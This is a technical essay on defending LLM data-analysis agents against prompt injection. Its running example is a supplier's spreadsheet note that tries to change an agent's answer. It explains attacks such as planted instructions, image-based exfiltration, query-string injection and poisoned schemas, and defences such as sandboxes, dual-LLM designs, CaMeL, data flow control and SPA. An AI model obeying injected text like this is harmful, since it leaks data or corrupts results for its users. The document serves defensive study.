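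Only someone who can see the answer benefits from this kind of leak. The supplier can't see it unless the answer contains an image from an outside address and the chat window loads it. A malicious user sees the answer directly, so the container should hold nothing that the user isn't allowed to read. Mounting the whole `sales` table and asking the model to mention only groceries wouldn't protect the other rows, because the code can read every row even if a read-only mount stops it from changing them.

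The format of the answer also affects how much data can leak. A chart or a paragraph can hide a lot of data. If the application accepts only one of eight region names, each answer can carry at most three bits, since 2³ = 8, and a user would need about 2,700 questions to extract one kilobyte.

A sandbox, like a permission check, doesn't check whether a calculation is correct, so the supplier's note could still change the answer to "South". It doesn't catch honest mistakes either. The power-system paper warns that an accepted result can come from analysing the wrong electrical network or operating point, with no sign of the error. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance doesn't cover manipulated answers and treats them as the user's responsibility, but an analyst who sees only a one-word answer would struggle to spot the manipulation.

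Files from the container are as suspect as the code that made them. If the application receives the result as a pickle file and loads it on the host, code embedded in the file can run there, outside the sandbox. Returning the result as short JSON and checking it against a schema avoids this. Wang and Zheng describe a related limit in chains of sandboxes, where each stage passes its output to the next. The operating system can deny a stage network access, but an attacker who hijacks that stage can still control what it passes on.

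### Signs of a breach

An agent that answers sales questions has little reason to start a command shell. Microsoft therefore advises companies to look for agent processes that have launched shells, download tools or programs that reveal the current user and network. Connections to unfamiliar addresses and new files in startup folders are also warning signs. The retailer has an easier task than most because its application should normally start only Docker, so any other program it launches is worth investigating.

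Microsoft published search queries for its Defender security product, but they have gaps. They find an agent by looking for "semantic kernel" in its command or folder name, so they would miss one that a developer started with `python app.py` from a folder called `sales`. The programs they look for are mostly Windows ones. A search for new processes also can't find code that reads a file and sends it elsewhere from within Python.

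For CVE-2026-25592, the queries could miss the most important step because Windows, rather than the agent, launches the malicious script when the user signs in. An investigator should also search for files that the agent's process wrote outside its usual folders, and for calls to the download helper in the agent's logs.

The search has to cover the whole time the company ran a vulnerable version. Suppose the retailer installed its agent on 1 October 2025 and upgraded on 1 March 2026. That is 151 days, but Microsoft's queries cover only the last 30 days unless someone changes them. The company may also have already deleted the older logs.

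Temporary containers make an attack harder to investigate, because Docker deletes the evidence along with the container. The application should save each question, the prompt, the generated code, the output and the time in a log that the container can't reach. If someone later notices the supplier's instruction, an investigator can find every prompt that contained it and read the code the model wrote in reply. If any of that code ran on the host, Microsoft advises treating the host as compromised and checking every system the host could reach.

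## Can the plan be written before the model sees untrusted data?

The model can write the plan before it sees untrusted data when the question and a description of the table are enough to write the code. For example, to find the region that sold the most last quarter, it needs only the column names (region, quarter and amount) and the company's format for quarters, such as `2026-Q3`. Applications usually include sample rows in the prompt, but the model can write the same pandas expression without them.

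Python then runs this expression on the whole spreadsheet, including the supplier's note. But pandas can't follow instructions in English. It loads the note as a string and does nothing else with it, because the code never mentions the notes column. The model could have mistaken the note for an instruction, but it had finished writing the code before Python opened the file.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design plan-then-execute. The model fixes its list of actions before the agent reads untrusted data, so nothing in the data can add an action. They call it code-then-execute when the plan is a program, as it is in most data agents. Sandboxes and database permissions limit what a hijacked model can do. Planning first instead keeps the supplier's text away from the model that writes the code, so the protection doesn't depend on how well that model resists injection.

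### What the SQL agent loses

One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an agent that queries several databases, analyses the results in Python, and keeps revising its queries and code until it judges the answer good enough. Anyone who can write to the databases can try to hijack the agent. In the safer version, no model reads anything from the databases, and only generated code handles the results. The agent can still write a query, analyse the result and draw a chart, but it can't read the result to decide whether it answers the question.

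Suppose half the rows in the spreadsheet say "Q3 2026" instead of "2026-Q3". An ordinary agent might detect that the total looks low, inspect the column and correct its query. An agent that plans first would add up only half the sales and could name the wrong region without warning.

Developers can recover some of this ability by having the plan test the data. The code could count the rows whose quarter doesn't match the expected format, and stop if it finds any. But the model has to write each test before it sees the data. If the developer instead lets a model read the result and decide whether to try again, the supplier's text can again influence what the model does.

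### Four ways around the plan

Planning first doesn't stop a malicious user, because the planner has to read the user's question. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the user doesn't need to know SQL, since a request in plain language can make the model write the harmful statement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the question from the prompt once the model has turned it into a query. This keeps the question from influencing the model call that words the answer, but the query may already be harmful, so the retailer still needs the restricted database account and the sandbox.

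Column names are harder to remove than sample rows. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that writes SQL for Oracle databases. Its accuracy score fell from 62.6% to 2.2% when the researchers removed column information from the prompt. An administrator chose the column names in the company's own database, but the sender chooses them in an uploaded spreadsheet. The retailer knows which four headings its supplier's file should have, so the application can require those and reject anything else. For an unfamiliar spreadsheet, the application could replace the headings with neutral names, but then the analyst would have to say which column holds the amounts.

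A schema may also contain more than names. *MCI-SQL* (2026) includes statistics computed from the data in its description of a table. A column's minimum and maximum are harmless if they are numbers, but a list of the most common values in a text column copies text from cells, which could include an injection. Descriptions can also mislead a model without containing instructions. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) uses a model to reword column descriptions and sample values without changing their meaning, to look for versions that make another model write the wrong SQL.

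If the application returns a failed query to the model for another attempt, as SAL can, the error message may quote a cell and bring untrusted text back into the prompt. The application can prevent this by returning only a fixed message, such as "conversion failed in column amount". The supplier could still trigger the error and make the model write a new draft, but couldn't use the error message to put their own text in the prompt.

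Finally, a plan can be exactly what the user wanted and still use a value the attacker chose. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent pays the attacker, even if the invoice contains no instructions.

Generated code can make this mistake too. Suppose the model decides to go through the regions one at a time:

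```python
for r in df["region"].unique():
    total = df.query(f"region == '{r}'")["amount"].sum()
```

The model wrote this code before seeing any data, and nobody hijacked the model. But the second line inserts a cell's value into a string that pandas evaluates, so a region name containing a quotation mark could change the expression, much as a city name did in Semantic Kernel. Code written in advance therefore still needs the checks and the sandbox.

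### Plans that have to read text

Now suppose the analyst asks which region had the most complaints about delivery. Searching the notes for "late" would miss "still waiting for the boxes" and would include "sorry for our late payment". A model therefore has to read the notes, including the supplier's.

The dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model writes the plan and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The plan might look like this:

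```python
counts = {}
for row in rows:
    if reader("Is this a complaint about delivery?", row["notes"]):
        region = row["region"]
        counts[region] = counts.get(region, 0) + 1
answer = max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The `reader` function sends one note to the quarantined model and accepts only true or false in reply. Even if the supplier's note fully controls that reply, it can change only whether its own row counts as a complaint. The supplier could have done the same by writing a false complaint.

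This loop uses the semantic filter that *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* defines, in which the model makes one true-or-false decision per row. *Sema* implements four other operators in which a model reads rows, and a poisoned row can do more damage in some of them:

| Operator | What the model produces | What one poisoned row can change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | True or false for each row | Whether that row stays |
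| Join | True or false for each pair of rows | Every pair that includes the row |
| Projection | A new value for each row | That row's value, which could be any text unless the developer limits it |
| Ordering | A ranking | The row's own position, and the order of rows that share a prompt with it |
| Aggregation | One result from many rows | Possibly the whole result |

These limits depend on the model reading each row, or each pair in a join, in a separate call. Separate calls are expensive, so *SEMA-SQL* (2026) puts several rows from both tables into one prompt when it joins them. This cuts the number of calls by a factor of 5 to 300 without reducing accuracy, but a poisoned row could then influence the decisions about the other rows in its prompt. *SEMA-SQL* also replaces model calls with equivalent SQL where it can, which is both cheaper and safer because the database doesn't interpret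 text in a cell as instructions.

With one call per row, a supplier who controls five rows can change the count of complaints by at most five. If North has 130 complaints and South has 90, that isn't enough to change the answer. A sum is easier to manipulate. If the quarantined model extracts the refund that each customer wants, a single row could add a billion pounds to the total. The application should reject implausible amounts or use the median, which one extreme value hardly changes.

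Some tasks need a text reply, such as a summary of the complaints. Ordinary software then stores the quarantined model's reply in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read. The summary may still be false, but it can't alter the plan.

The quarantined model's output may also contain private data. Suppose the model receives a supplier's email together with the company's internal notes, and the plan sends its reply to the supplier. An instruction in the email could make the model copy the notes into the reply. The attacker doesn't need to add a tool call, because the plan already includes sending the reply. The simplest remedy is to give the quarantined model less data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a temporary agent for each task that receives only the data it needs, and that the system discards afterwards.

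### CaMeL

When a task needs private data and untrusted text together, the system has to track which is which. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this tracking to the dual-LLM design. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before the program calls a tool, CaMeL checks these records against that tool's policy.

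The retailer's policy for email might require every recipient's address to come from the company directory or the analyst's question. It might also let only employees receive figures from the sales table. If a plan included a call to email the table to an address taken from the supplier's spreadsheet, CaMeL would block the call because it breaks both rules.

The guarantee is that untrusted text can't change the program and that a tool never receives a value its policy forbids. It depends on an honest user, a correct interpreter and complete policies. Girrens and Wang see the policies as the weak point, because developers write them separately for each tool. In its benchmark, *CapLite* (2026) reran CaMeL with a different set of policies for each group of tasks.

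That benchmark was AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. None of them involves much data analysis, so the results are only a rough guide to how much these defences would hamper a data agent.

CaMeL's planner has to write code to parse a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. A database schema already contains most of this information. The planner also has to anticipate everything that might happen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches, while plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Most questions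 about a sales table should need plans closer to the AgentDojo ones.

The number of tasks completed depends heavily on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with several models on AgentDojo tasks without an attack. Completion rates across the two defences ranged from 26% with one model to 67% with another.

### Data flow control in the database

A database can also track where data came from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes data flow control, in which an administrator writes rules about which rows may contribute to a query's result. The rules use provenance, a record of the input rows behind each output row. If a query joins row a₁ to rows b₁ and b₂ and then adds up the results, the provenance of the total is:

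a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂

Here × means that the query joined two rows, and + means that it combined the results. The database might save time by combining b₁ and b₂ before the join, which gives a₁ × (b₁ + b₂). A rule's result must not depend on that choice, so the system always applies the rule to the expanded form.

To prevent prompt injection, every table gets a column called `sanitized`. It is false for anything that a user or an agent writes, until some check marks the row as safe. The rule for the sales table would be:

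```
POLICY OVER sales
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

`bool_and` returns true only if every contributing row is marked as safe. Otherwise, the database drops that result row before the model can read it. No model takes part in this decision, so the supplier can't use a prompt injection to change it. But the protection depends on the marks being right, and a check that searched for suspicious phrases could easily miss the supplier's note.

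The rule also blocks harmless results. All the supplier's rows start out unsanitised, so the database would drop the total for North as well as the note, even though a sum of numbers can't contain an instruction. The retailer could avoid this by copying the region, quarter and amount into a separate table, checking that each region and quarter is on a list and that each amount is a number, and marking those rows as safe.

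Data flow control seems to slow queries very little. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports almost no slowdown on a standard set of analytical queries in five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. The system avoids the slowdown by rewriting each query so that the database checks the rule as it computes the answer. Storing the full provenance can be far slower, and *Data Flow Control* (2026) puts the slowdown at between 20% and a factor of 10,000. These figures cover query time, not completed tasks, so they don't show how often a rule would delete an answer that an analyst needs.

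Data flow control also judges each query separately. For instance, an administrator can require every published figure to cover at least three people. The user who worked out one taxpayer's bill by subtracting two totals would still satisfy that rule if each total covered at least three people, because the subtraction happened outside the database. *Environment Steering* (2026) notes that data flow control wasn't designed for agents that take several steps, text that a model has transformed, or tools that act on the outside world.

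### SPA

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, checks the whole plan before running any of it. SPA calls the planner once per question, and the planner writes a plan from six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop. The plan language has no arithmetic, so a data agent would need a tool such as a database to add up sales. If a plan fails a check or a tool returns an error, SPA stops and doesn't let the planner try again.

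Each value has a confidentiality level, C, and an integrity level, I, which measures how far the system trusts it. When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest C and the lowest I among them. (This assumes that the levels form a simple scale, though SPA allows more complicated orderings.) A value may go from a source s to a destination d only if:

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

In other words, the destination must be allowed to receive data that sensitive, and the data must be as trustworthy as the destination requires. Suppose the email tool requires an integrity of 2, the analyst's question has an integrity of 2, and the supplier's text has 0. The analyst asks the agent to email a summary of the supplier's text to a colleague. The colleague's address has an integrity of 2 because it came from the question. The summary has 0 because it came from the supplier's text, and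 summarising doesn't raise integrity. SPA applies the lowest level to the whole call, so it rejects the plan even though the analyst asked for the email.

The test results show how often this kind of conflict occurs. Girrens and Wang ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
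| No label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% |

When the agent planned first but used no labels, attackers succeeded four times. Adding label checks stopped those four attacks, but the share of completed tasks fell by almost half. Hiding the tools' descriptions from the planner, in case an attacker had written them, lowered task completion even more, mostly because SPA then couldn't match the plan to the tools it had. None of the four versions is an undefended agent, so the table doesn't show how much planning first lowers task completion on its own.

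The label checks are still worth having. The attacks mostly planted instructions, which planning first is good at stopping, while labels are meant for cases like the altered invoice. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests attacks that lie dormant between questions. They suggest making the checks less restrictive by setting a separate requirement for each argument, so that the email tool could require a trusted address but accept an untrusted summary.

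AgentDojo also measures how many tasks an agent completes while under attack, but that figure is less reliable. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of the attacks overwrite information the task needs. In one case, the injection replaced the contents of the bill the user wanted to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task with any defence.

SPA can also reuse results from earlier questions. It stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of what the result contains. In a version of the benchmark with several questions per task, the label checks lowered the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. That 0.2% includes two attacks that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

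### What a proof of security covers

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every attack will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore defines security in a form that a computer can check by proof. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

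Suppose the retailer's plan is to email the supplier the sales total for the supplier's own products. The supplier learns this total from either agent, so sending it isn't a security failure. But if a note makes the real agent add a rival's total, the supplier learns something that the imaginary agent would never have sent. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if two runs, one with each secret and both with the same attacker's text, look different to the attacker. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for every pair it leaks, some text from the attacker would make the imaginary agent leak that pair too.

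Dongol applied this definition to 25 small example agents, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. An AI coding tool generated the proofs, but Isabelle would reject a faulty step. People still have to judge whether the definitions describe real agents.

Three of the examples are dual-LLM agents. The one that doesn't record where data came from leaks private notes, because the quarantined model can quote them in a reply. The one with CaMeL-style records is secure whatever the quarantined model writes, but only because it blocks every reply based on the notes, including honest ones. In the third, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this leak, which Dongol leaves for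 later work. SPA addresses the leak by giving every step in a branch the labels of the branch's condition.

The most general result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the system permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. For the retailer, this would mean disabling email and uploads before any model reads the notes. The agent would then be unable to email its answer. The definition doesn't account for this loss, because the imaginary agent has the same restriction, so even an agent that refuses to do anything would meet it.

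The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes a single tool call, but an injected program can do more. For example, it could copy private data into a variable that the plan was already going to send, and removing other tools wouldn't prevent that. Dongol proves a similar result for injected programs, but only if a sandbox discards their changes and the system restricts both what they can read and what they can call.

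The proofs also assume that the model can't bypass the system's checks and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of the agent's actions. They don't cover mistakes by the planner, and they don't directly cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a database that returns different rows for different queries. Any data that an injection could fetch must be treated as already in the agent's memory.

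For a data agent, the biggest omission is damage that reveals nothing. If the supplier's note makes the agent double the South figures and save the table, the agent could still count as relatively secure because the supplier receives no data.
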